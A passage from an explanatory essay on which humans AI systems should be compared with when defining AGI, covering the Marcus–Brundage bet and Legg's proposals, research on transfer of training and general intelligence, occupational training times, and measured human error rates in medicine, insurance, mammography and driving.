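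The most useful evidence is a comparison in which humans and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, the humans often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the input explicitly flagged the uncertainty. This result concerns particular people doing a particular task under known conditions, and it identifies a specific way in which the models did worse.

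The economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite analyses that they say show models can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations. They also cite an estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. These studies date from 2023 to 2025, so they concern much older models. They also use the whole workforce as the standard, although the claim in dispute is about individuals. The surgeon in the table can also do only a small fraction of the work in the other three occupations.

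The same reply plays down AI proofs of open mathematical problems, partly on the ground that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. That caution was fair for the examples available at the time, but it doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which OpenAI announced a solution in September.

The two sides also disagree about error. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want AGI to resist systematic failure. Chen and colleagues point out that people have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert falsehoods confidently. If such failures disqualify machines, they should disqualify people too. But the comparison depends on how often people and machines go wrong, and on what kinds of mistakes they make. One reader of Daily Nous suggests that a philosophy professor could say roughly which of their answers were likely to be wrong, whereas a language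 model's errors are unpredictable. Pointing out that people make mistakes too is therefore an incomplete reply without measured error rates.

### "If your AGI definition excludes most humans"

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes a blunter version of Chen's argument. It criticises definitions that require a machine to do anything that any human can do on a computer. Because "any human" includes Einstein, this standard is higher than the ordinary human ability it seems to describe. The author calls this an accidental sleight of hand. People present AGI as a human-level milestone, then call it distant because current models fall short of a level that almost no humans reach.

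The author would use several terms instead. "Baby AGI", which the author thinks clearly exists already, solves new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack other abilities, such as long-term memory. "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. A system that matches the best humans at everything would count as a weak form of artificial superintelligence (ASI).

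One commenter reversed the title's claim, saying that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans. The commenter argued that the interesting things humanity does are done by people whom most humans can't match. For years people had read warnings that AGI might kill everyone, and the machines in those warnings could do far more than an average office worker. Calling a much weaker machine AGI would mislead those readers.

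The author replied that the warnings were mostly about superintelligence, the subject and title of Nick Bostrom's book, and that age alone isn't a strong reason to keep a muddled term. Both have a point, but the author is asking what people mean by "general intelligence" when they apply it to each other, while the commenter is asking which machines would change the world. An average person is a sensible reference for the first question but a poor one for the second, because average people do not invent vaccines or design weapons on their own.

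As a compromise, another commenter suggested comparing the machine, on every computer task, with "the median human who has been given one month of training." The commenter reasoned that most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, yet it seems fair to expect an AGI to play as well as a casual player.

Giving the typical person a month to learn each task fixes a fault in the typical-person standard, which doesn't require a machine to do anything that most people have never tried. But a month is arbitrary. It is long enough to learn chess to a modest level but far too short to learn law or Japanese. Suppose a median person would score 45 at translation after a month and 80 after five years. The machine in the table scores 60, so it would meet a one-month standard but not a five-year one.

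The post's author preferred "appropriate training", and would give the machine the same training if it needed it, since no system could know an organisation's classified procedures in advance, for example. This standard is close to the trainable-person standard but lower than the specialist-in-each-job standard, because specialists are not just median people who received training. Universities select their physics students, many of those students leave, and a median adult might never become a research physicist however long the course lasted.

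Defining AGI by the ability to learn still leaves open which human a machine should be compared with. Some readers of the post favoured the view of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that AGI is about not knowing how to do something and then figuring it out. The post's author agreed, but complained that Byrnes expects a machine to do this as well as a human genius.

### Legg's typical human and Marcus's reliable machine

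Shane Legg proposed a form of the typical-person standard in 2023. Marcus, replying at the time, quoted him as defining AGI as "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can *typically* do. The word "typical" sets the level of performance, and "typically" limits the range of tasks, excluding surgery and wiring.

Legg also said that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass. Marcus thought Legg was the one moving the bar. He preferred his own definition from about 18 months earlier, which described AGI as flexible and general intelligence, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He recalled no controversy about it then. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI with five criteria. Ordinary untrained people could meet only three of the five, and Marcus said the field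 generally thought the criteria were reasonable.

One of Marcus's two objections to Legg was that machines were not close to meeting even the lower standard. In 2023 he doubted that they could handle unusual situations on the road as well as typical drivers, reliably answer questions about a new film, or follow the rules of chess after being told them. These challenges were fair on Legg's own terms, because ordinary people can do these things or quickly learn them, but they describe the systems of three years ago.

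His other objection was that the standard was too low. People are bad at long multiplication, he pointed out, but nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average human. We expect a machine to do what we ask, and to decline when it can't. He wanted the field to keep aiming for the computer in *Star Trek* rather than lower its aim to something better than "Joe Sixpack".

Marcus's calculator example is a strong argument for reliability, but it doesn't support his own definition very well. He says he would refuse to buy a calculator with reliability "comparable to" a person's. Buyers judge a calculator by what they need it for, not by how well a person would do. Marcus may be right that an AGI should meet the same standard. He would then be asking for a dependable tool, and a machine's mistakes could not be excused because people make just as many.

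According to The Decoder, Legg now distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later.

In the first stage of his proposed test, the system must pass all the typical human tasks. In the second, teams of people with full access to the system search for weak points for months and must find none. An ordinary person would do badly if experts spent months looking for their weaknesses, so the second stage is fair only if a "weak point" means something that a typical person can do and the machine can't. With that definition, the test is a good answer to the worry about medals and films, because it tests ordinary abilities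 directly.

### The Marcus and Brundage test

The ten tasks that critics cited against OpenAI's Astra model in September began as a wager. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that if AI systems could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus would give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage would give $20,000 to one that Marcus chose. They say that four of the tasks are ones "that one might expect of ordinary adults", two require expert ability, and four push to the limits of the most proficient humans. Taken in order, the list divides like this:

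| Human comparison | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn a new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

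It is hard to think of any person who could reach the pass mark of eight. A machine that did everything in the first two rows would match ordinary adults on all four of their tasks and experts on both of theirs, but it would score six and fail. A machine that did everything in the last two rows would need only two of the ordinary tasks, so it could pass without being able to follow a film or a novel.

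Even the first row may be too demanding. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that the biographies and obituaries should match the length and quality of those that professional journalists write for the New York Times. One participant in gleem's Physics Forums discussion, *On Progress Toward AGI*, doubts that most people would find the first four tasks as easy as Marcus expects.

These problems don't make it a bad bet. Marcus and Brundage state which people each group of tasks represents, and they claim only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They also let developers spend roughly $1 million on computing and ten person-weeks tailoring a system to a task, because people who write great screenplays have seen films first. Ten separate systems would not count. A machine that passed would be remarkable by almost any standard. The problem is treating failure as evidence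 that a machine is less capable than an ordinary adult, which the scoring cannot show.

On the day Astra came out, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it impressive but said the key question was how robust its abilities were. He added, in a passage quoted in the Physics Forums discussion, that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Within days, OpenAI reported that Astra had formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, the kind of work involved in the tenth task. The bet requires more breadth, with success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

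Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses the standard of a "well-educated adult", and Forrester accuses him of then shifting the debate to the ten tasks. The order of events is partly in Marcus's favour, since the bet came first and he didn't invent a harder test after seeing Astra. Still, the AGI Society notes that he referred directly to the ten tasks when he answered Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. He could reasonably have used either standard, but a model's failure to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay isn't evidence that it falls short of a well-educated adult.

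Roytburg writes in Fortune that a well-educated adult "can write an Oscar-caliber screenplay", then quotes Basil Halperin as saying that, by that standard, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin may be right that AI has not matched well-educated adults, but the screenplay example doesn't support this, because almost none of them could write one either.

### Matching the person to the question

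Each of the three standards suits some questions. An ordinary individual is an appropriate comparison when the question is whether a machine has the broad competence that people recognise in one another. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant needs to compare the machine with accountants, because they would otherwise do the work. A firm whose work changes every year may care more about how quickly the machine learns, which makes a trainable person the better comparison.

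An argument goes wrong when its evidence is about one of these people and its conclusion is about another. Both enthusiasts and critics can make this mistake. Someone might show that a model matches a typical adult, call it AGI, and then conclude that it can outperform people at most paid work because OpenAI's charter defines AGI that way. The machine in the four-job table would match a typical adult but couldn't do any of the four jobs if each required a score of 80. Replacing "human" with "ordinary adult", "qualified accountant" or "Nobel laureate" throughout the argument usually reveals the mistake.

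Sometimes the audience makes the switch. The LessWrong commenter worried that if a developer announced an AGI that matched the average person, readers who had learned to associate AGI with human extinction could think the machine they had been warned about had arrived, even if the developer stated its definition clearly.

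## Experiments on how far human skill carries over

The surgeon in the four-job table scored 20 at wiring. She may never have studied it, or she may be unable to learn it however well an electrician taught her. The difference matters because if each person could learn only a few jobs, the trainable-person standard would describe an ability that nobody has.

Psychologists have studied how far skill carries over in two main ways. They measure transfer by training people at one task and testing them on another. They also give many people several tests to see whether the same people do well on all of them. The results seem to conflict, because training in one skill does little for unrelated skills, yet people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

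### Estimating areas and marking words

Schools in 1901 claimed that many of their exercises improved pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth, in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether this happens. They asked six people to guess the areas of paper shapes, with three squares of known size for comparison. The participants then practised on rectangles, checking the true area after every guess, and retook the original test.

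By the end of practice, the six participants' average errors on the rectangles were between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres. Their average errors after training on triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size were between 5.2 and 21 square centimetres. Training reduced the error on these shapes by 81% for one person and by 17% to 30% for three people, while the remaining two people's errors increased.

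The test changed the shapes and also stopped showing participants the right answers, which they had seen during practice. Even on rectangles of the practised shape, their average errors in the final test ranged from 3.3 to 14.7, so losing the feedback explains much of the drop. The fairest comparison is between the two parts of the test, where five of the six participants improved more on the rectangles than on the other shapes.

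The exception was the participant whose error fell by 81%. This person had noticed that their guesses tended to be wrong in one direction and learned to allow for it, which helps with any shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that training probably carries over only where two tasks share "identical elements", such as a habit or a piece of knowledge.

In another experiment, Thorndike and Woodworth had five people practise marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. When they later looked for other pairs of letters, their accuracy improved most for pairs that included *e* or *s*. They also got faster, but so did eight people who had not practised, who were 5% to 14% faster on their second attempt. Another participant spent about 250 minutes marking verbs, which cut the time by 30% and halved the errors. The same person was hardly any faster at marking other parts of speech and made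 50 errors instead of 15.

The samples were tiny, and Thorndike and Woodworth called the experiments "rough". They also pointed out that they had tested only how well people did a new task, not how quickly they could improve at it. Practice at one task might leave someone no better at another but able to learn it faster. These experiments could not have detected that benefit, which would be large for a worker changing jobs.

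### What a chess master remembers

Experiments with chess players show more clearly what an expert has learned. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner, who each saw positions for five seconds and then tried to rebuild them from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

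Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. All three players now did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. A better general memory would have helped with both kinds of position, so the master's advantage on real positions had to come from knowledge of chess.

Their explanation was that masters see familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five items, and each item is a group of four or five pieces, a master can remember more than 20 pieces. A beginner needs a separate item for almost every piece. Random boards contain few familiar groups, so most of the master's knowledge is useless there.

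Experts keep a small advantage on random material, although textbooks widely repeated that they lose it entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 study, which had only three players and could easily have missed a small effect.

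On random boards, stronger players recalled about one extra piece for every 400 points of Elo, the chess rating system. A 400-point gap means the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as many points as the weaker one in games between them. On real positions, the same gap corresponded to about five extra pieces. Gobet and Simon explain the small advantage on random boards through chunks as well. Masters know so many patterns that a few appear on random boards by chance, and a computer simulation of this process also recalled random boards better as it learned more chunks.

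The main conclusion therefore still holds after the correction. Most of what a chess master gains from years of practice is knowledge of chess positions, which is little use in bookkeeping.

### Training meant to improve the mind in general

Some researchers hoped that demanding activities would strengthen abilities that people use everywhere. Learning chess or the violin, for example, might improve concentration and so help with mathematics, which would be far transfer. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled experiments on children who had learned chess, learned music or practised working-memory tasks, which involve holding information in mind while using it.

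All three kinds of training appeared to work at first. Sala and Gobet measured the gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. Chess lessons raised results on other mental and academic tests by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The gains were 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training.

Most of the benefit disappeared in better experiments. Children may try harder on a test because they expect their training to have helped or enjoyed doing something new. Researchers can allow for this by giving the comparison group another engaging activity.

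| Training and what it was meant to improve | Gain over children who did nothing special | Gain over children who did another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music: other mental and academic skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory: other mental and academic skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory: similar memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The last row shows near transfer, which is almost unchanged under the stricter comparison. The evidence against chess lessons was thin, because Sala and Gobet found only one chess study with an active comparison group, and its effect was 0.10.

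*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined ten meta-analyses covering 21,968 people and corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. After this correction, working-memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks by 0.19 standard deviations and on other tasks by 0.01. When chess, music and video-game training were included, the overall effect on tasks unlike the trained ones, known as far transfer, was zero.

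Near transfer also varied with age. Under the strictest comparison, children without learning disabilities gained 0.49 on similar memory tasks, while non-elderly adults gained 0.14. Sala and colleagues suggest that children learn faster. If so, a standard based on what "a person" could learn should specify the person's age.

Some researchers dispute the results for music. *Near and far transfer* reanalyses a 2020 study by Sala and Gobet, *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, and finds a significant benefit. It argues that Sala and Gobet left out near-transfer results for some comparisons but not others. *Formal String Instrument Training in a Class Setting* also reports gains in several general abilities among primary school children. Music may therefore be a partial exception, but a benefit that depends on including near transfer would not show that learning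 the violin helps with unrelated work.

Sala and colleagues go too far when they call the lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition". They studied training programmes, most of them with about 20 people in each group, and measured the effects immediately afterwards. Years of school or work could have effects that such programmes do not. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of education raised IQ scores by about one to five points.

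School also teaches skills that many jobs require. Surgeons, electricians, bookkeepers and translators all need to read instructions and record what they have done. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory predicts that reading will help with all four jobs because it is an element of each. A skill can therefore be specific and still be useful in many jobs.

### The general factor

The evidence from correlations is very different. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* describes 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 mental tests. In each of the 55 possible pairs of tests, people who did better on one test tended to do better on the other. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number for each person, called the general factor, or *g*.

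In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), Warne and Burningham tested whether a general factor of mental ability also appears outside rich Western countries. They gathered 97 sets of test results from 52,340 people. A single factor appeared clearly in 71 of the sets. In 23 of the others, several narrower factors correlated well enough to form one general factor. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variation in scores. The rest came from narrower abilities and measurement error.

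This contradicts part of Thorndike and Woodworth's case. They argued that abilities were separate partly because early studies had found no correlation between, for example, noticing misspelled words and multiplying accurately. Later studies did find correlations between abilities, but later training experiments mostly support Thorndike and Woodworth.

General ability also predicts how well people do their jobs, though less strongly than psychologists used to think. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reduced the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which covers 40,740 people and uses only studies from this century, puts it at 0.22.

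If two workers in the same job are chosen at random, and test scores and performance both follow bell curves, the worker with the higher score will be the better performer about 67% of the time when the correlation is 0.51, 60% when it is 0.31, and 57% when it is 0.22. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The gap between the first two estimates comes mainly from a statistical correction. If a firm hires only applicants with high test scores, its employees' scores will be close together, which makes the link between scores and performance look weaker than it would among all the applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards.

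Earlier researchers worked out the adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom firms had almost always hired on some other basis. The correlation needs to rise by about 67% when a firm picks the top half of applicants by their scores on the test itself, but usually by less than 10% when the firm has used another method. Sackett and colleagues often made no adjustment. Critics think this is too cautious and that the new estimate neglects differences in job complexity.

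Measures tied to a particular job predicted performance better than general ability did. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give a correlation with job performance of 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which applicants answer planned questions. This fits the experiments on transfer, since knowledge of a job predicts how well someone does it better than their score on abstract puzzles does. Job-knowledge tests are useless, however, for choosing people who will learn the job after being hired.

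### Why both findings can be true

The two sets of results are compatible if people differ in how quickly they learn but most of what they learn is specific to the subject they study. Suppose Ana gains three points for every week she studies any subject, and Ben gains two. After ten weeks of bookkeeping, Ana scores 30 and Ben 20, while both still score 0 at translation. They then study translation for ten weeks and again score 30 and 20.

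Anyone who tested them at the end would find that the better bookkeeper was also the better translator, even though learning bookkeeping had not helped either of them translate. The example shows how a general factor can exist without any far transfer, although real people are less consistent across subjects, and someone who learns languages quickly may learn bookkeeping slowly.

Sala and colleagues give much the same explanation for people who excel in several fields. Such people learn faster than others, so they can acquire more than one set of specific skills. The same explanation may apply to the link between chess and intelligence. Gobet and Simon reported in 1996 that the few existing studies had found no general advantage among chess players, but Sala and Gobet's later review found one of half a standard deviation. They think cleverer people are more likely to take up chess and to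 become good at it.

Differences in learning speed may not be the only cause of the general factor. The Ecuador study found that word knowledge tests were especially closely related to this factor, and suggests that knowledge of words and concepts contributes to many kinds of thinking. People also differ in schooling and health, which could affect many scores at once. All of these explanations could hold even if practising one skill, such as chess, did not improve an unrelated one, such as bookkeeping.

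The surgeon's low score at wiring is therefore poor evidence that she could not learn it. People who get into medical school probably learn faster than average, so she might well become a good electrician, but she would have to study wiring first.

### How long it takes to learn a job

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, sorts jobs into five zones by how much preparation they need:

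| Job zone | Typical preparation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 months | Dishwasher |
| 2 | 3 months to 1 year | Customer service representative |
| 3 | 1 to 2 years | Electrician |
| 4 | 2 to 4 years | Accountant |
| 5 | More than 4 years | Surgeon |

These figures leave out general schooling, and formal qualifications can take much longer. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. A general surgeon in the United States normally spends four years at university, four at medical school and at least five training in a hospital. Learning both jobs would take about 17 years, so someone who began at 18 would finish at about 35.

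A person has 47 years between 18 and 65 to train and work. Three training courses as long as the surgeon's would take 39 of them, leaving eight to do the jobs. O*NET lists roughly 900 occupations, and learning them all would take 225 years even at three months each.

Gobet and Simon cite an earlier estimate, by Simon and Chase, that a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours, or ten years, of intense practice. An accountant could become a tax adviser without starting again, because the two jobs share knowledge. This is near transfer, in which skill carries over between similar fields, and it would not help the accountant much with surgery.

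"She could learn any job" can mean that she could learn whichever job she chose, or that she could learn all of them. Given these times, nobody could learn all of them, though it may be roughly true that some people could learn whichever one they chose.

A LessWrong commenter proposed one month of training for the median person, which would be enough for some jobs in the first zone but for none in the other zones.

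### Breadth that belongs to a society

One response to these figures is that the wide range of human skills belongs to societies and shouldn't be expected of individuals. Adam Smith gave the classic explanation in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He described a workshop where ten men divided pin-making into separate steps and together produced more than 48,000 pins a day. He thought that each man, working alone and without training, could not have made 20. People become more productive by specialising, and they can specialise because they can trade for whatever they no longer make themselves.

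Smith also thought that specialisation creates much of the difference in ability between people. He wrote that a philosopher and a street porter differ less by nature than through habit, custom and education. The trainable-person standard rests on a similar idea. The general factor suggests that people do differ in how easily they learn, though it does not show how much of that difference is natural.

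The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a related argument about knowledge in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people who lived there ate a plant called nardoo, which is poisonous unless prepared correctly. The explorers ate it without following the full method, and Burke and Wills died. They could not work out in a few weeks, by intelligence alone, what the Yandruwandha had learned over generations.

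This weakens the argument that inventing chess and the Boeing 747 proves that each human mind is general. No individual could design and build a 747 from nothing. A society supplies the knowledge and divides the labour, but it can fill 900 occupations only because individuals can learn such different things. A baby born to a family of fishermen, for example, can grow up to be a lawyer.

Comparing a machine with one person can therefore be unfair in either direction. A language model trained on a large part of what people have written starts with knowledge accumulated by many societies, from far more text than any individual has read. But a person may have had years of supervised practice that the model never received.

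### What nobody has tested

The direct way to find out what people can learn would be to assign randomly chosen adults to random occupations and train them for as long as each job normally requires. Researchers could then count how many became competent surgeons or electricians. Nobody has done this, for practical and ethical reasons.

Existing evidence comes from people who chose their occupations and then passed selection by schools and employers, so the surgeon's 13 years of training may not be enough for a median adult. Studies of job performance have the same gap because they cannot measure people who were never hired. Even conscript armies, which assigned people to trades, often used aptitude tests to decide who learned what.

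The evidence supports the trainable-person standard to the extent that someone's current skills are a poor measure of what they could learn. It does not show that a typical person could learn every job, and the general factor gives some reason to doubt it. Every existing job qualifies if "a person could be trained" means that at least one person could, but fewer do if it means that a median adult could, and nobody knows how many fewer.

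## How often trained people make mistakes at work

Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He was referring to theorems, including one of his own, which show that no machine can answer every mathematical question without ever being wrong. These theorems do not settle how much a machine could do if people allowed it occasional mistakes. Turing argued that mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods, so it would be unfair to hold a machine to a stricter standard.

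Turing (1950) later distinguished two kinds of machine error. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine do something its designers did not intend. An error of conclusion is a false statement from a machine that is working as designed. Any machine that draws general conclusions from limited observations, as scientists do, will sometimes make errors of conclusion. A chatbot that invents a court case while its hardware is working properly has also made an error of conclusion.

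Turing argued that some mistakes are excusable but didn't say how many. If a machine only has to match a trained worker, we need to know how often trained workers make mistakes.

### Missed diagnoses

Doctors' mistakes are among the most closely studied. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 347 patients on the general medical wards of five Swiss hospitals for *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*. They counted any missed opportunity to reach the right diagnosis in time as a diagnostic error, and found at least one in 52 patients (15%). Forty-three of those patients came to some harm.

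Experts found these errors hard to count. Two experienced doctors separately read every record, using the same checklist, and disagreed about 48 of the 347 patients. Both independently saw an error in only 18 cases, and they settled their disagreements in meetings with senior colleagues. The reviewers also knew how each case had turned out, unlike the doctors treating the patient.

Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, used American insurance claims instead. They studied 302,837 hospital admissions of people aged 65 or over for ten emergency conditions, including strokes and heart attacks. In 13,550 cases, or 4.5%, an emergency department had sent the patient home during the previous nine days. Some of those visits must have been for unrelated problems, so Lin and colleagues subtracted the rate at which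 similar patients visit emergency departments anyway. That left 3.2% as potential diagnostic errors, ranging from 2.1% for one type of bleeding in the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscesses.

The Swiss and American figures have different denominators. The 15% is a share of all patients on the wards and includes delays during their stay. The 3.2% is a share of people who turned out to have one of ten diseases, and counts only those whom a hospital had first sent home. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate of 5.08% for outpatients in the United States, or about 12 million adults a year. A machine with a 5% error rate could therefore look better or worse than doctors, depending on the study used for comparison.

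Even the best achievable error rate is above zero. An emergency department could miss almost no heart attacks if it admitted everyone with chest pain, but many healthy people would then have unnecessary and sometimes harmful tests. Lin and colleagues note that, for this reason, earlier studies of heart attacks and blood clots in the lung treated a miss rate below 2% as acceptable.

### Professionals who disagree about the same case

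In many jobs nobody ever learns the right answer. For example, an insurance underwriter can price a policy well, and the insurer can still lose money if the building burns down. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein dealt with this problem in the book *Noise* (2021) by measuring how far professionals differ when they judge the same case.

*Noise*, Collins's blog post about the research behind the book, explains that the researchers express the difference between two underwriters' quotes as a percentage of their average. If one quotes $200 and another $400, the difference is $200 and the average is $300, which gives about 67%. The researchers repeat this for every possible pair.

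*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that when staff at one large insurer judged the same case, the median difference was 55% between underwriters and 43% between the staff who decide how much to pay on claims. A difference of 55% could mean quotes of $7,250 and $12,750 for the same policy. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%. Only 48 underwriters took part, according to Insurance Thought Leadership, but Collins reports similar results for ten kinds of decision at two financial firms, where the average differences were 48% and 60% and experience did not seem to help.

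Two different prices can't both be right, but everyone could also agree on a price that is far too low, so disagreement gives only a minimum for error. People also give different answers when they judge the same thing twice. Collins cites a study in which pathologists judged the severity of the same biopsies twice, and the correlation between their first and second judgments was 0.63. In another study, programmers estimated the same project twice, and their answers differed by a median of 71%.

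These results make it hard to test a machine against a single expert. A machine that always quoted the insurer's average price would often be far from any particular underwriter's price, and an observer might count the gap as the machine's mistake.

### Error rates for designing safer workplaces

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants and railways need to estimate human error before an accident happens. Their field is called human reliability analysis. One common method is HEART, which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s. It starts with a typical error probability for each kind of task:

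| Kind of task | Chance of error each time |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% |
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |
| Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 9% |
| Routine and highly practised, needing little skill | 2% |
| Returning a system to its normal state by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.3% |
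| Completely familiar and well designed, done by a practised, motivated person with time to correct mistakes | 0.04% |

The analyst then raises the figure to account for bad working conditions. A severe shortage of time to notice and correct errors multiplies it by 11. If the analyst judges that half of this effect applies to a job, the multiplier is 6, and a 0.3% chance of error becomes 1.8%.

These numbers are planning estimates based partly on expert judgment, not counts of real mistakes. Still, the highest is more than a thousand times the lowest, and a claim that a machine is "as reliable as a person" could refer to either.

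### Reading mammograms with and without AI

Breast screening provides an unusually good comparison, because researchers can assign women at random and later learn who had cancer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this system with one in which AI helped radiologists find suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. The AI group had 53,043 women and the other group had 52,872, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

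The radiologists working without AI detected 73.8% of cancers, while those with AI support detected 80.5%. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, so the higher detection rate did not come with a higher rate of false alarms.

The 26.2% that the radiologists missed without AI are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Not all of these misses were mistakes, because some tumours grew quickly and were not yet visible on the scan.

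Nearly all of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while Gommers and colleagues give interval cancer rates of 1.55 with AI and 1.76 without. The fall in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused illness, and the trial did not measure this or count deaths from breast cancer. It did show that radiologists could do at least as well with 44% less reading.

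Radiologists took part in both groups, so the trial compares people who had AI with people who did not. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* directly compares an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish screenings. When the AI was set to match the radiologists' rate of false alarms, it flagged 1,273 of the 2,033 cancers and the radiologists flagged 1,291.

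The totals were almost equal, but the cancers were often different. The AI flagged 117 interval cancers, which are cancers that the radiologists' whole screening procedure failed to catch, while the first radiologists flagged only 39. This definition accounts for part of the gap. The AI also overlooked some cancers that radiologists found.

Radiologists' error rate also depends on the setting. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, routine screening by two readers had found 61% of the cancers in a set of mammograms. When radiologists read the same images in an experiment where half of the women had cancer, they found 81%, but the share of healthy women they cleared fell from 98% to 67%. They were presumably readier to suspect cancer when it was common. A machine that found 70% of the cancers would detect more than the routine screening did but fewer than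 the radiologists in the experiment.

### Driving without a human

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The rates below are crashes per million miles and include those in which the other driver was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
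|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo calculates the benchmark from police reports and total traffic. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts the injury figure for unreported crashes. Quartz (2026) says the comparison is with humans on identical routes, which overstates its precision. Waymo acknowledges that it does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

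Quartz cites analysts who object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The comparison therefore can't show how the cars would do on an unfamiliar, snowy mountain road, which many human drivers could manage.

The benchmark predicts about 58 crashes with serious injuries over this distance. Waymo had about three, a difference far too large to be luck. Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison, because at the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would produce only about three.

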